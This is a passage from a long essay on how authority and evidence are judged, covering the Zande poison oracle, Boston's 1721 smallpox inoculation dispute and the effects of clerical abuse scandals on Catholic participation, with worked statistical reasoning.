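The second fowl does correct for the strength of the poison, though. With only one fowl, a strong batch would condemn almost everybody, but with two, guilty and innocent verdicts are equally likely however strong the poison is. The mathematician John von Neumann later recommended the same method for getting fair results from a bent coin, which is to toss it twice, ignore the pair if both tosses match, and otherwise use the first.

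Repeating the test would also have made sense if the poison could have detected guilt. If each fowl gave the right answer 90 per cent of the time, the two would agree in 82 per cent of cases, and about 99 per cent of those shared answers would be right. Two tests of a good oracle would seldom have disagreed, so frequent void verdicts were evidence against this one, and the Azande could have counted them without borrowing any foreign idea of proof.

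The calculation assumes that nobody influenced the result, but the questioner decided when to order another dose and how long the operator should hold the bird. A man who thought the accused was guilty could have let his opinion affect these choices, knowingly or not, and through them the verdict. The Azande knew that people could cheat. A prince chose his operators for their honesty because false verdicts could ruin his subjects.

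### Explaining failures

In the session with the five dead fowls, the answers conflicted twice. The men asked whether a relative of Magadi should observe the mourning taboos until Magadi's death was avenged, and the answer was yes. They asked whether doing so would kill the relative, and the answer was again yes. One man suggested that Magadi had died of leprosy and so nobody should avenge him, but the others disagreed.

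When the men asked whether a man called Bamina would be safe in another settlement, the first fowl survived, which meant that he would be, but the second fowl gave the opposite answer. One man suggested that the oracle was tired, like a chief who had been hearing cases for hours. Another thought it had foreseen a misfortune short of death. The men took the two answers together as a bad omen and then asked who was threatening Bamina.

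Azande had several standard explanations for an oracle's failure, and each allowed them to go on believing in oracles:

- Bad poison. The gatherer might have picked the wrong creeper, or the powder might have lost its strength. The fault then lay with one packet, which the owner could throw away.
- A broken taboo. Anyone who came near the poison was supposed to have avoided sex for about five days and certain foods, including fish and elephant meat, for three or four. Nobody could prove that every man present had done so.
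- Witchcraft. A witch could spoil the poison, which is why some owners hid it in a hollow tree. A failure then became another sign that witches were about, and so another reason to need an oracle.
- A badly put question. After a ten-minute speech, someone could always find a detail that the questioner had left out or an ambiguity that he had left in.

The Azande could partly test whether the poison was at fault, since they expected good poison to kill some birds and spare others. They threw away poison that had become too weak. They also knew that sunlight made it stronger and that full-grown fowls died too quickly. But they had to ask an oracle to find out whether a witch had interfered.

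Many of the oracle's answers also led people to act in ways that made the answers impossible to check. According to the oracle, Bamina would die if he stayed in his old home and also if he moved to the one he had just built. If he went somewhere else and lived, he would never learn what would have happened in either. Suppose 95 per cent of people who move house survive the next year, and an oracle's answers about who may move are random. The people warned against moving stay where they are, so nobody tests the warnings. Of those permitted to move, 95 per cent survive, so the permissions look 95 per cent accurate.

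### Polanyi's comparison with science

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, thought scientists protect their beliefs in much the same way as the Zande. *The Stability Of Beliefs* (Polanyi, 1952) gives three reasons why Zande beliefs were so stable. The first is circularity, in which people answered each objection by relying on beliefs that nobody was questioning at that moment. The second is a reserve of extra explanations, and Evans-Pritchard had counted eight for an oracle that contradicted itself. Polanyi calls the third "suppressed nucleation". A rival idea, such as natural poisoning, needs many supporting facts before it makes sense, but people dismiss the facts one at a time because they don't yet have the idea.

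Evans-Pritchard asked Azande what would happen if someone gave a fowl the poison without addressing the poison. They did not know or care, and thought it would waste good poison. If the bird died, they would say the poison had been bad.

Polanyi illustrates circularity with an explorer's story from elsewhere in Africa. A lion killed a man who had just found more honey than his companion. A soothsayer declared that the envious companion had turned into the lion, a poison ordeal confirmed it, and the companion confessed. Polanyi takes the confession to be sincere, which would mean that the man accepted his guilt because he shared his accusers' beliefs. But the explorer also mentions torture, so the story is weak evidence of what the man believed.

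Chemistry offers better examples. In the 1880s Svante Arrhenius proposed that salts and acids partly split into charged particles in water, with a fixed balance between split and unsplit forms. Measurements fitted this theory for weak acids such as vinegar, but not for common salt or sulphuric acid. For more than thirty years chemists listed the mismatch in textbooks as "anomalies of strong electrolytes", and most gave up the theory only after someone had worked out a new one.

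Polanyi also describes H. B. Baker, who reported that some chemicals stopped reacting when they were extremely dry. Baker dried some samples for up to three years, so when others failed to repeat his results, chemists could assume that the samples hadn't been dried enough. Later chemists stopped believing in the effect because it no longer fitted their theories, although nobody had disproved it. Polanyi compares their dismissal of it to the Azande's refusal to try the poison without addressing it. He thought that science was "more often right" about what to ignore, but that nobody could fully justify this view without declaring a personal belief in science.

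In *African Traditional Thought and Western Science*, the anthropologist Robin Horton agrees with Evans-Pritchard that Azande reasoned well "in the idiom of their beliefs". He attributes the difference between traditional and scientific thought to how aware people are of alternatives to their beliefs. Polanyi's own example, the dispute over Arrhenius's theory, supports Horton. Arrhenius's critics could publish a rival theory, and when a good one appeared, they could test it against thirty years of printed measurements. No Zande kept a list of void verdicts, so anyone who came to doubt the oracle would have had to start a record from scratch.

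Arrhenius's theory had also made successful predictions about weak acids, so chemists had a reason to tolerate its failures. Polanyi could answer that calling these predictions successes already takes the scientists' side. That answer is less convincing for the oracle's contradictions, because the Azande themselves required the two tests to agree. They could excuse any single void verdict, but to excuse void verdicts in about half of all consultations, they would have had to suppose that each of those involved bad poison, a broken taboo or some other fault.

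### Why divination lasts

People in very many societies have practised divination, the use of a ritual or device to reveal hidden facts. In *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, Hong and Henrich (2021) treat it as a technique that people use because they think it gives accurate information. They built a mathematical model of how people could come to overrate it. In the model, people start with an expectation and revise it using their own experience, what others tell them and what they see others do. They become overconfident if their initial expectation is strong, if others keep quiet about failures, or if they assume that everyone who consults a diviner believes in divination.

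Keeping quiet about failures has a large effect. Suppose that a method is right half the time, and that people report every success but only 40 per cent of failures. Out of 100 consultations, a listener hears of 50 successes and 20 failures, so the method appears to be right 50 times out of 70, or about 71 per cent of the time. In general, if a is the true accuracy and r is the share of failures that people report:

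apparent accuracy = a ÷ [a + (1 − a)r]

If people reported every success but only one failure in ten, a method that was right half the time would seem 91 per cent accurate. A listener could correct for this if she knew what share of failures was reported, but she can't count the failures that nobody mentions. A Zande oracle owner might have had a particular reason to keep quiet, since reporting a failure invited the question of whether he had broken a taboo.

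In his dissertation, Hong adds that people often fail to compare a method's successes with what chance would produce. Some Nuosu in south-west China, for example, predict an unborn child's sex from dreams, but a guess would be right about half the time.

The Azande fit this account fairly well. They ranked princes' oracles partly by results and took great trouble to keep the poison pure, which would have been pointless if they hadn't cared about accuracy. Because courts required everyone to use the oracle, a young man who saw his elders consult it could also have overestimated how firmly they believed in it. But the model shows only that such errors could sustain a useless method. Finding out how much each error contributed would require comparing what diviners predicted with what happened and with what people later said had happened.

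The sociologist Omar Khayyam Moore proposed in 1957 that a diviner could be useful because the answers were random. He was writing about the Naskapi, hunters in Quebec and Labrador who heated a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and read the cracks and burnt spots as a map of where to hunt. If hunters keep returning to the places where they last did well, caribou may learn to stay away.

Suppose hunters choose the northern of two valleys 70 per cent of the time. Caribou that have learned this stay in the southern valley, so the hunters find them on only 30 per cent of trips. Hunters who were equally likely to choose either valley would find the caribou half the time, wherever the caribou went.

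The idea spread through anthropology textbooks, and Barrett and Doughty (1999), in *Magic, Innovation and Decision Making*, still called Moore's analysis "classic". The evidence for it is poor. Vollweiler and Sanchez (1983) argue in *Divination* that the hunters did not randomise their hunting, and that caribou numbers did not rise and fall with human hunting. They also found no society in which a random device had made hunting or farming random, because people steered the results towards what they already wanted to do.

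Even if Moore had been right about the Naskapi, randomness helps only against an opponent who is trying to predict you. An unpredictable answer might have been useful when Zande princes asked the poison where and when to attack, but not when the question was about an illness, which doesn't adapt to the patient's plans.

The anthropologist Pascal Boyer explains divination by what it does for people in a dispute. When someone in a small community has to decide who caused a misfortune, any neighbour who names a culprit may have a motive and will make an enemy. In *Why divination?* (2020), Boyer argues that a diviner's verdict has an advantage over such testimony. It gives most people a version of events they are willing to accept and leaves almost all of them little worse off. *Truth-making institutions*, by Mercier and Boyer, groups divination with oaths, ordeals and jury trials as ways of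 establishing an official account. In *"Following the science" is a dangerous illusion*, Boyer accuses politicians of using "the science" in the same way, to avoid responsibility for their own decisions.

In one case that Evans-Pritchard watched, a man called Mekana asked the oracle whether the evil influence on his wife came from his own household or her grandfather's. The poison's effect on two fowls indicated the grandfather's. Mekana then asked his father-in-law to have all the women there blow out water as a sign of goodwill, and was careful not to accuse any one of them. Because the oracle's verdict had taken the place of a personal accusation, everyone could make peace through this small gesture.

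Other people paid far more, because a man whom the oracle found guilty of killing by witchcraft owed compensation for a death he hadn't caused. Boyer's account also leaves much of the oracle's everyday use unexplained, since Azande consulted it about their health, their crops and where to live when they had no quarrel with anyone. A coin toss would have cost less than two fowls, but it would not have convinced a man of his guilt, because a verdict persuades the losing side only if they think it is probably true.

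Azande went on consulting the poison oracle under British rule, even though the colonial courts refused to recognise witchcraft or accept the poison as evidence, and the oracle's verdicts lost most of their legal force. This suggests that its authority rested on more than its role in settling disputes. Evans-Pritchard kept a supply of the poison for his own household and his neighbours, and found consulting the oracle as satisfactory a way of running his affairs as any other he knew.

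Husbands complained that the new courts rejected the only conclusive proof of adultery. The men they accused also complained, because a woman's word could now convict them and they could no longer appeal to the poison to clear their names.

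## A minister, a physician and smallpox inoculation in Boston, 1721

The Zande kept no record of the poison oracle's verdicts, but a Boston doctor kept a record of his patients when he tried inoculation, a new and widely hated way of preventing smallpox, in 1721. Within a few years, people on both sides of the Atlantic were arguing about his figures.

Smallpox arrived in April on ships from the West Indies. Boston had about 11,000 people, and its last epidemic had ended in 1703, so few of its children had any immunity. October was the worst month, with 411 deaths, and smallpox caused more than three-quarters of the town's deaths that year, according to Research History's *The Boston Smallpox Epidemic, 1721* (2011).

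Inoculation meant putting fluid from a smallpox patient's pustule into a small cut in a healthy person's skin. The recipient usually had a mild case of smallpox and was then immune. Vaccination, which uses a milder virus, came into use only at the end of the century.

### Rival claims to authority

Cotton Mather, who proposed inoculating Bostonians, was a minister and a Fellow of the Royal Society, the scientific society in London. Two physicians, Emanuel Timonius and Jacobus Pylarinus, had written in the Society's journal about inoculation in Constantinople. On 6 June Mather sent Boston's doctors a summary of their reports and asked them to meet to discuss it. The doctors never met, as George Lyman Kittredge recounts in his introduction to the 1921 reprint of *Several Reasons*, a broadsheet by Mather and his father, Increase.

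Only one doctor, Zabdiel Boylston, was willing to try inoculation. He had learned medicine as an apprentice and had no degree. He couldn't experiment on himself because he had already had smallpox. On 26 June he inoculated his six-year-old son and two people he enslaved, a man and a small boy, and all three recovered.

William Douglass, a Scot who led the opposition, was the only doctor in Boston with a medical degree. In a newspaper letter in July he dismissed Boylston as "a certain Cutter for the Stone" (a surgeon who removed bladder stones) and called inoculation "far fetched and not well vouched". The selectmen, who ran the town, also opposed inoculation. They heard a French surgeon, Lawrence Dalhonde, describe horrible after-effects in Italy, Spain and Flanders. They published his testimony with a statement by the town's physicians that inoculation had killed many people. By Kittredge's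 time, historians thought Dalhonde's stories were mistaken or invented.

The selectmen also had a newspaper print a certificate in which John Forland repeated what a doctor on one Greek island had told him about disasters on another. Mather mocked it as a story somebody heard from somebody who heard it from somebody else. In August, James Franklin, Benjamin's elder brother, launched the *New-England Courant*, which became the opponents' newspaper.

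Boston's best-known ministers mostly favoured inoculation, and six of them signed a public defence of Boylston. Many of their parishioners thought it was a sin to make oneself ill or to avoid a punishment from God. A tobacco seller named John Williams published a series of syllogisms to prove that inoculation was unlawful. The ministers' recognised authority on whether inoculation was a sin did not extend to whether it was safe.

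Two of Goldman's tests, credentials and the number of experts on each side, favoured Douglass in July 1721. He had the town's only medical degree, and nearly all its doctors agreed with him. Mather could point to his Fellowship of the Royal Society, but John Checkley, a shopkeeper with an old grudge against him, had already written to the astronomer Edmond Halley asking him to certify whether Mather was a Fellow. In November someone threw a lighted grenade through a window of Mather's house, but the fuse fell out.

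### The testimony of Onesimus

Mather had first heard of inoculation from Onesimus, a man he enslaved. His parishioners had given him Onesimus in 1706, and Mather named him after a slave in the New Testament. When Mather asked whether he had ever had smallpox, Onesimus answered "both, Yes, and No". He said that an operation in Africa had given him "something of" the disease and would protect him for life, and he showed Mather the scar on his arm. Mather reported this in a letter to London dated 12 July 1716, quoted in Boston 1775's *First instructed in it, by a Guramantee-Servant* (2020). Mather called the people who used the operation "Guramantese". Kittredge took this to mean a people in what is now Libya, but Onesimus was more likely from West Africa.

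Mather had tried for years to convert Onesimus to Christianity and failed. In the same month that he praised Onesimus's intelligence to the Royal Society, he decided to "dispose of" him. Boston 1775's *The Freeing of Onesimus Mather* (2020) explains that this meant setting him free, on conditions.

Mather later questioned other Africans in Boston, who described the same operation. He stressed that they did so "without any Combination, or Correspondence", which is the independence that Goldman asks for. Opponents mocked these witnesses. In *Inoculation of the small pox as practised in Boston*, an unsigned pamphlet that James Franklin printed in 1722, Douglass called them an army of "half a Score Africans" and said that no people on earth were worse liars. He also asked why they had never mentioned inoculation before, although Boston had been free of smallpox for nearly twenty years. Even Mather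 expected his readers to give more weight to the two physicians, the "Superiour Persons in the Levant".

Onesimus and Timonius described inoculation similarly, which was good evidence that the practice existed, because a man enslaved in Boston and a physician in Constantinople could hardly have coordinated their stories. Mather wrote down Onesimus's account only after reading Timonius's, so he may have remembered the two as more alike than they were. But Onesimus also had a scar from the operation, and that evidence didn't depend on Mather's memory. Although Onesimus had been through the operation himself, as an enslaved man he had much lower standing than the physicians who had described it from Constantinople.

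Mather could not learn from his testimony how often inoculation killed people. Anyone who had died of it in Africa was not in Boston to describe it, so Mather would have heard only from survivors even if one in five had died. The Africans he questioned told him that nobody died of it.

### Douglass's objections

Douglass's contempt for the African witnesses was prejudice, but he also had reasonable objections. The most serious was that inoculated patients had real smallpox and could pass it on. *On Infection from Inoculated Small Pox* (1811), a letter to a medical journal, describes a child inoculated in 1796 whose parents kept a shop. Seventeen people caught smallpox from the child, and eight of them died.

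Douglass claimed that inoculation had made the epidemic in Boston spread faster. He compared this epidemic with the one nineteen years earlier, which had lasted ten to twelve months and killed fewer than 400 people. *On the Contagion of Inoculated Small-Pox* (1811) defended his claim. The timing counts against it, because the disease had already reached most parts of the town in July, when Boylston had inoculated only a few people. By the end of October he had inoculated 56. They could have caused much of that month's deaths only by starting long chains of infection.

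Douglass also wanted careful observation before doctors used a procedure that could kill, and in July 1721 there had been very little. About 15 per cent of people who caught smallpox naturally in this epidemic died. If inoculation had been equally deadly, Boylston's first three patients would still have had a 62 per cent chance of all surviving (0.853³), so their recovery was weak evidence that it was safer. By 7 September he had inoculated 35 people without a death, which would have had only about a 0.4 per cent chance of happening at that death rate. A careful doctor could reasonably have refused to inoculate anyone in July, but by September he had a strong reason to look into Boylston's results.

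It was harder to find out whether inoculation gave lasting immunity. Douglass said he knew of many Africans who caught smallpox in Boston after telling their masters they had already had it. Some may have been wrong about which disease they had had before, but he was right to ask whether immunity lasted. Some opponents also feared that the procedure would slowly poison the body, and a few months of recoveries could not rule that out.

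### Boylston's figures

Boylston published his results in London in 1726, in his *Historical account of the small-pox inoculated in New-England*, and presented the book to the Royal Society with Isaac Newton in the chair. The James Lind Library's *Zabdiel Boylston's evaluation of inoculation against smallpox* gives his counts:

| | Died | Survived | Total | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught smallpox naturally | 844 | 4,915 | 5,759 | 14.7% |
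| Inoculated | 6 | 276 | 282 | 2.1% |

Natural smallpox was therefore 6.9 times as deadly as inoculation. If the two had been equally dangerous, about 41 of the 282 people inoculated would have died, and the chance of six or fewer deaths would have been far below one in a million.

But the two groups may have differed in other ways, because nobody assigned people to them at random. Mather boasted that the inoculated included the children of "Eminent Persons", who may have had better food and nursing than most Bostonians. Other patients, such as small children and people Boylston enslaved, had little choice.

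Some of Boylston's patients were in poor health before he inoculated them. John Osborne, a captain who was inoculated along with his wife, described five of the deaths in a postscript to Jurin's *A Letter to the Learned Dr. Caleb Cotesworth*. One was a gentleman already so ill that his friends hoped inoculation would cure him, and another was his sister, who was also weak. A third was a servant whose household left her in a cold upstairs room while they were all ill. Mather reported patients aged from one to seventy, and others told Jurin that some were pregnant.

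Some patients had already caught smallpox when they were inoculated. Osborne mentions an apothecary's housekeeper whose pustules appeared on the third day, too early for inoculation to have caused them. Counting her death makes inoculation look more dangerous than it was. Other patients were probably immune from an earlier attack, and counting them makes inoculation look safer than it was. Two of the people Boylston enslaved hardly reacted to inoculation, and he suspected they had had smallpox before.

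These problems would have to be very large to explain the whole difference. Suppose that half of the inoculated were already immune, so that the six deaths occurred among only 141 people, and that those 141 were healthy enough to have half the usual risk of dying from natural smallpox. Natural smallpox would still have been about 1.7 times as deadly for them as inoculation. Unreported mild cases could not explain the whole difference either. For 844 deaths to be only 2.1 per cent of natural cases, about 40,000 people would have had to catch smallpox in a town of 11,000.

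The table compares inoculation with having smallpox, but a healthy person was choosing between inoculation and the chance of catching smallpox. On these figures, inoculation lowered a person's own risk of dying if their chance of catching smallpox was more than about one in seven (2.1 ÷ 14.7). More than half of all Bostonians caught it in 1721, even though many adults were already immune from an earlier attack, so almost everyone who was not immune and stayed in town faced a higher chance than that. Someone who could wait out the epidemic on a remote farm might have faced a lower one.

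Douglass objected that inoculated patients could infect others, and Boylston's figures do not measure this. If all 282 patients would otherwise have caught smallpox, inoculation saved about 35 of them. But if they caused 241 additional natural cases, fewer than one per patient, those cases would have killed about as many people. Nobody traced who infected whom, so the benefit to the town is much less certain than the benefit to the patients.

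### Jurin's collection of cases

In 1722 Thomas Nettleton, a physician in Yorkshire, suggested settling the argument by comparing death rates. He sent figures to James Jurin, a physician and the secretary of the Royal Society, who began collecting cases from anyone who had them. According to the James Lind Library, Jurin recorded only whether each patient lived or died, because people could dispute how ill someone had been.

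Jurin's first list covered 182 people inoculated in England. Claudius Amyand, a serjeant surgeon, had inoculated 17 of them, a clergyman three, and "A Woman at Leicester" eight. Jurin counted each patient once, regardless of who had performed the inoculation.

To leave his opponents little to dispute, Jurin also counted against inoculation two of the English deaths that its supporters blamed on other causes, which gave a risk of one in 91. He did the same with five deaths among Mather's rough total of 300 in New England, for a risk of one in 60. House-to-house surveys in Yorkshire, Chichester and Haverfordwest had found 4,626 people with natural smallpox, of whom 856 died, or nearly one in five. In the same year and neighbourhoods, 82 people had been inoculated. About 15 of them would have died at the death rate for natural smallpox, but none did.

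Jurin used London's burial records to answer people who thought it mad to risk inoculation to avoid a disease they might never catch. Over 42 years, smallpox accounted for 65,079 of 903,798 burials, or about 72 in every 1,000. He excluded 386 in every 1,000 who had been stillborn or had died very young of other causes, on the assumption that they had never had smallpox. Among the remaining 614, there were 72 smallpox deaths, which gave a lifetime risk of dying from the disease of about one in eight or nine. This figure already allowed for people who never caught it.

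Jurin's numbers also cast doubt on some of the testimony from both sides. Inoculation was more dangerous than its supporters in Turkey and Africa had said, but far safer than the selectmen's witnesses had claimed. A doctor from Constantinople had assured Jurin that one old Greek woman had inoculated many thousands of people there without losing any. By 1726 Jurin had recorded 13 deaths among 624 people inoculated in England, or 2.1 per cent, the same rate as in Boston. At that rate, the woman would have lost about 40 of every 2,000 patients.

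Counting worked here because people died of smallpox or recovered within weeks, hundreds had been inoculated, and both sides could agree on who had died. Readers still had to trust whoever did the counting. Boylston was reporting on his own patients, and Jurin could not check most of what his correspondents sent him. Jurin's office won the figures a hearing that the woman at Leicester could not have. But critics now had something specific to attack. In the 1730s they complained that inoculators turned away pregnant women and the sick, which made their results look better. Other doctors could answer this criticism of the sample with more cases.

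Douglass and his allies eventually made Boylston agree to stop inoculating, but the epidemic was over by then, according to another James Lind Library article. When smallpox returned to Boston in 1730, Douglass offered inoculation to his own patients. He still called Mather rash and credulous, and dismissed Boylston's book as "jejune, lame, suspected".

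## What abuse scandals did to the authority of the Catholic Church

Catholics cannot check in their lifetimes whether a priest can forgive sins or whether the bread at Mass becomes the body of Christ, whereas Boylston's critics could ask for more cases and count the deaths. The Church can hardly lose authority by being proved wrong on such questions, but it can lose authority through the conduct of its clergy. From the mid-1980s in the United States and the early 1990s in Ireland, newspapers reported that priests had sexually abused children, and later that their superiors had covered it up.

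### Why costly acts persuade

Joseph Henrich, one of the two anthropologists who developed the theory of prestige, proposed in 2009 that people protect themselves against liars by watching what speakers do. He used the term "credibility-enhancing display" for an act that a person would be unlikely to perform without holding the belief they profess. Someone who recommends solar panels, for example, is more persuasive if she has them on her own roof. Religions have many such displays, including fasting, martyrdom and celibacy. A celibate priest gives up sex and children, which few men would do if they didn't believe in God.

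Suppose one believer in 50 would accept a celibate life, but only one unbeliever in 1,000. A man's celibacy then multiplies the odds that he believes by 20. This is evidence that he is sincere, but not that God exists. By Goldman's formula, his belief supports the doctrine only if he would have been less likely to hold it had it been false, and a seminary would presumably have taught him the same thing whether or not it was true. Displays like celibacy can reassure a learner that an adviser isn't lying, but not that he is right. When nobody can test whether advisers are right, their sincerity may be most of what a learner can judge them by.

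Surveys fit Henrich's theory well. In *Mentalizing skills do not differentiate believers from non-believers*, Maij, van Harreveld and colleagues (2017) used five studies with more than 67,000 participants to compare two possible sources of belief in supernatural beings: skill at working out what others are thinking, and having seen credible religious acts while growing up. Only having seen such acts reliably separated believers from non-believers. In *The Origins of Religious Disbelief*, Gervais, Najle and Caluori (2021) tested three theories on a nationally representative sample of 1,417 Americans and found that low exposure to such acts was the strongest predictor of disbelief.

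These are correlations, a limit that *The amoral atheist?* acknowledges in reporting similar results for Americans and Swedes. Parents who go to Mass every week also pass on friends, habits and a community. Adults who have lost their faith may remember their parents as less devout than they really were. One experiment, by Aiyana Willard, Henrich and Ara Norenzayan, found that people were more willing to bet on a strange claim after an actor had backed it with a costly act. But the claim was scientific, and believing it briefly during an experiment is not much like holding a religious faith for life.

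### Following the damage from place to place

If priests gain authority by acting on what they preach, they should lose it when they are caught doing the opposite. *Losing my religion* (Bottan and Perez-Truglia, 2015) measured what happened in American neighbourhoods after the press first reported an accusation against a priest with ties to the area.

Bottan and Perez-Truglia started with a list of accused clergy compiled by Bishop Accountability, a non-governmental organisation that requires newspaper reports or court documents as evidence of an accusation. From church directories and press articles, they worked out where each priest was working when the accusation became public and where he had allegedly abused children. They dated each scandal by the first article in a newspaper that circulated in the area. If a paper reported in 2003 that a priest now in one town had abused a child in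 another in 1975, they counted a scandal in both towns in 2003. They found 3,024 scandals between 1980 and 2010. Because they were studying the effects of the news, they did not have to establish whether each accusation was true.

Places with many scandals might have been losing churchgoers anyway. The economists therefore compared each zip code, or postal area, with its own past, after allowing for what was happening elsewhere in the same year. In simplified form, they fitted this equation:

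outcome = a × (scandals in the last 0–3 years) + b × (scandals 4 or more years ago) + c × (scandals in the next 2 years) + controls

Here a is the short-term effect of one scandal, b is the long-term effect, and c measures any change before the news broke. A clearly negative c would mean that the decline had begun before the scandal, so the news could not have started it. For Catholic schools, church employment and donations, c was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The timing of the news also had little to do with local conditions, since accusations usually came decades after the abuse, and many followed a single *Boston Globe* story about the former priest John Geoghan in January 2002.

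In the long term, each scandal reduced the number of Catholic schools in an area by 0.068, or 5.3 per cent of the average. Employment in religious establishments of all denominations fell by 3 per cent. Catholics made up about 30 per cent of the population in the affected counties, so if they accounted for the whole fall, religious participation among them dropped by about 9 per cent.

Bottan and Perez-Truglia also used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, to study people raised Catholic. In the first few years after a scandal, the share who still called themselves Catholic was 14.2 percentage points lower, and most of those who left had joined another denomination. Later, the share was 10.4 points lower, but other denominations showed almost no gain, and most of those who had left Catholicism had no religion. By then, the share attending services more than once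 a month, which averaged 61 per cent, was down 12.2 points.

The economist Daniel Hungerman estimated in *Substitution and Stigma* that the scandals brought non-Catholic faiths more than $3 billion in donations. Baptist churches benefited a good deal, but the Episcopal Church did not, even though its services are much closer to Catholic ones. Perhaps the people who left the Catholic Church wanted to avoid reminders of it.

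Each scandal also reduced the charitable donations that local taxpayers listed on their tax returns by about 1.3 per cent in the long term. Bottan and Perez-Truglia estimate that the national loss was roughly $2.36 billion a year, assuming that people who don't list their donations reacted in the same way. By comparison, lawsuits and other direct costs had totalled about $3 billion over forty years.

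Belief in God and in an afterlife did not measurably change. The estimates were rises of 0.6 and 1.2 percentage points respectively, and Bottan and Perez-Truglia conclude that belief did not fall as much as attendance did. The evidence for this is stronger for belief in an afterlife, where the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of 10. The interval for belief in God runs from a fall of 12.5 points to a rise of nearly 14, which just includes a fall as large as the one in attendance.

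The method also leaves out any damage that the news did everywhere at once. A Catholic who stopped going to Mass after reading about Geoghan, but lived in a town with no scandal of its own, is part of the comparison group. Bottan and Perez-Truglia estimate that local scandals explain 23 per cent of the net loss of 1,130 Catholic schools between 2002 and 2010. If national coverage also drove families away, the total share due to the scandals is higher.

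Still, the effect in neighbouring zip codes was less than half as large, although people there could read the same newspapers. If Catholics had only been revising their opinion of priests in general, distance should have mattered less. The pattern looks more like betrayal in Baier's sense, which requires that someone had trusted this particular man or parish. Disruption to the parish could explain part of it, since there may have been lawsuits where the abuse took place, and a priest may have been removed from the place where he was serving. But the falls were similar in both kinds of place, so neither lawsuits nor removals can be the whole explanation.

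### Belief, trust and guidance

Catholics can distrust priests and still believe in God, and they can stop asking the Church how to live without deciding that its doctrines are false. Turpin and Willard (2022), in *Credibility Enhancing Displays, religious scandal and the decline of Irish Catholic orthodoxy*, separated these attitudes in a 2017 survey of 247 baptised Irish Catholics. They asked respondents whether they still called themselves Catholic and whether they had rejected the Church's teachings as guidelines for their lives. They used the term "liminal" for those who had rejected the teachings but still called themselves Catholic.

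| | Catholics | Liminal Catholics | Ex-Catholics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 97 | 60 | 90 |
| Believe in God | 99% | 100% | 23% |
| Belief in Catholic doctrines (seven-point scale) | 5.2 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Agreement with Catholic moral positions (seven-point scale) | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Parents' religious practice (seven-point scale) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Average estimate of the share of priests who have abused children | 20% | 36% | 40% |

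The liminal Catholics, about a quarter of the sample, all believed in God, but they agreed with the Church on contraception, divorce and similar questions hardly more than ex-Catholics did. Even those who accepted its teachings overall were much less convinced by its moral positions than by doctrines such as the Virgin Birth. Many Irish Catholics seem to have given up the Church's moral guidance first. The scandals can't be the only reason, since Irish society was becoming more liberal anyway.

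Turpin and Willard measured contempt for the clergy by asking people to estimate how many priests were abusers. All three groups gave high figures. In the United States, 5.3 per cent of priests active between 1950 and 2009 had faced at least one allegation of abuse, according to research that the American bishops commissioned. Irish rates may differ, but even loyal Irish Catholics guessed about four times that share. People who had rejected the Church guessed higher still, though they may have come to think worse of priests after leaving.

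Religious practice at home may help explain why some people stayed. Ex-Catholics remembered much less of it than Catholics did, while liminal Catholics did not differ reliably from Catholics once Turpin and Willard allowed for age and other factors. Someone who associates the faith with her family has a reason to keep it that doesn't depend on trusting bishops. But the questionnaire asked, among other things, whether parents had been good Catholic role models, and an angry ex-Catholic may interpret that phrase differently from a contented one.

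Turpin and Willard also conclude that a low opinion of the clergy undermines belief in specifically Catholic doctrines but not belief in God. This is plausible, because a person can believe in God without relying on a priest, whereas Catholic doctrine gives priests the power to forgive sins in confession. However, the evidence is thin. Among practising believers in the first group, the estimated effects on belief in doctrine and belief in God were the same size (−0.07). Only the effect on doctrine was statistically significant, and both were close to the usual threshold.

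An earlier experiment tried to observe such an effect directly. Turpin, Andersen and Lanman (2018), in *CREDs, CRUDs, and Catholic Scandals*, told 185 Irish Catholics over 30 that the study tested memory for news stories. After two unrelated stories, one group read about a priest who died a martyr, another about an unrepentant abuser whose superiors were complicit, and a third about cooking. Participants then sorted religious words and words meaning "real" or "imaginary" as quickly as possible, a test meant to detect beliefs they might not admit to. They also filled in questionnaires on belief, Catholic identity and rejection of Christianity.

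Reading about the martyr or the abuser made no significant difference to any of these measures. The amount of religious practice people remembered from childhood did predict their questionnaire answers. Turpin and colleagues point out that everyone in the sample still identified as Catholic after more than two decades of such news. Many had probably found a way to live with it, for instance by blaming a few bad priests, so they learned little from reading about one more case.

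The experiment could also have missed a real effect. Turpin and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect only effects that explained at least 5 per cent of the variation between people. That corresponds to a gap of about half a standard deviation between groups, which is a lot to expect from a single newspaper article, although they doubt that anyone would care about a smaller effect.

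Over a longer period, religious affiliation in Ireland has fallen. Turpin and Willard report that the share of people with no religion in the European Social Survey rose from 14 per cent in 2002 to 32 per cent in 2018. In the census, where many people put down the religion they were born into, the share rose from 4 per cent in 2002 to 10 per cent in 2016, when 78.3 per cent still ticked Catholic. In a 2011 poll for the Iona Institute, a conservative Catholic think tank, almost a third of Irish Catholics said they would not be concerned if the Church ceased to exist. These figures cannot show how much the scandals contributed, because in the same decades Ireland became rich and families prayed less at home.

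### Did the concealment do more harm than the abuse?

Catholics can condemn a priest who commits abuse and still trust the Church that ordained him. That becomes harder once they learn that a bishop knew. Concealment also changes what they can infer about every other priest. Suppose that 5 per cent of parishes have had an abusive priest. If the diocese makes every case public, people in a parish with no reported case can be confident that there was none. If it hides four cases in five, the chance that such a parish had one is still about 4 per cent (0.04 ÷ 0.99). The lack of a reported case then gives little reassurance, and people have to guess at the true number, which may be one reason why Irish estimates are so high.

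The evidence doesn't show that concealment did more damage than the abuse itself. People hate child abuse whoever commits it, and a 2003 Irish study by Helen Goode, Hannah McGee and Ciarán O'Boyle found that the public was horrified by the abuse as well as by the betrayal of what priests stood for. The Irish experiment cannot separate the effects of abuse and concealment, because its article described both an abuser and complicit superiors.

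The American data only hint at whether the Church's losses came from its own conduct or from the abuse itself. Religious employment fell by about 3.2 per cent where an accused priest was working and 2.8 per cent where he had allegedly committed the abuse, though the margins of error are wide. The places where he was working often had no known victims, so parishioners there may have been angry that the Church had sent him to them, but they may equally have feared for their own children. The losses also grew for about four years after the first report. During that time newspapers might have revealed a cover-up, more victims or a conviction, and Bottan and Perez-Truglia did not separate the effects of these.

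A better experiment would use four versions of the same story: one with abuse, one with concealment, one with both, and one with neither as a control. Turpin and colleagues suggest studying people who have heard less about clerical hypocrisy than the Irish have. The questions should cover trust in bishops and willingness to take the Church's advice, since belief in God would probably change last.

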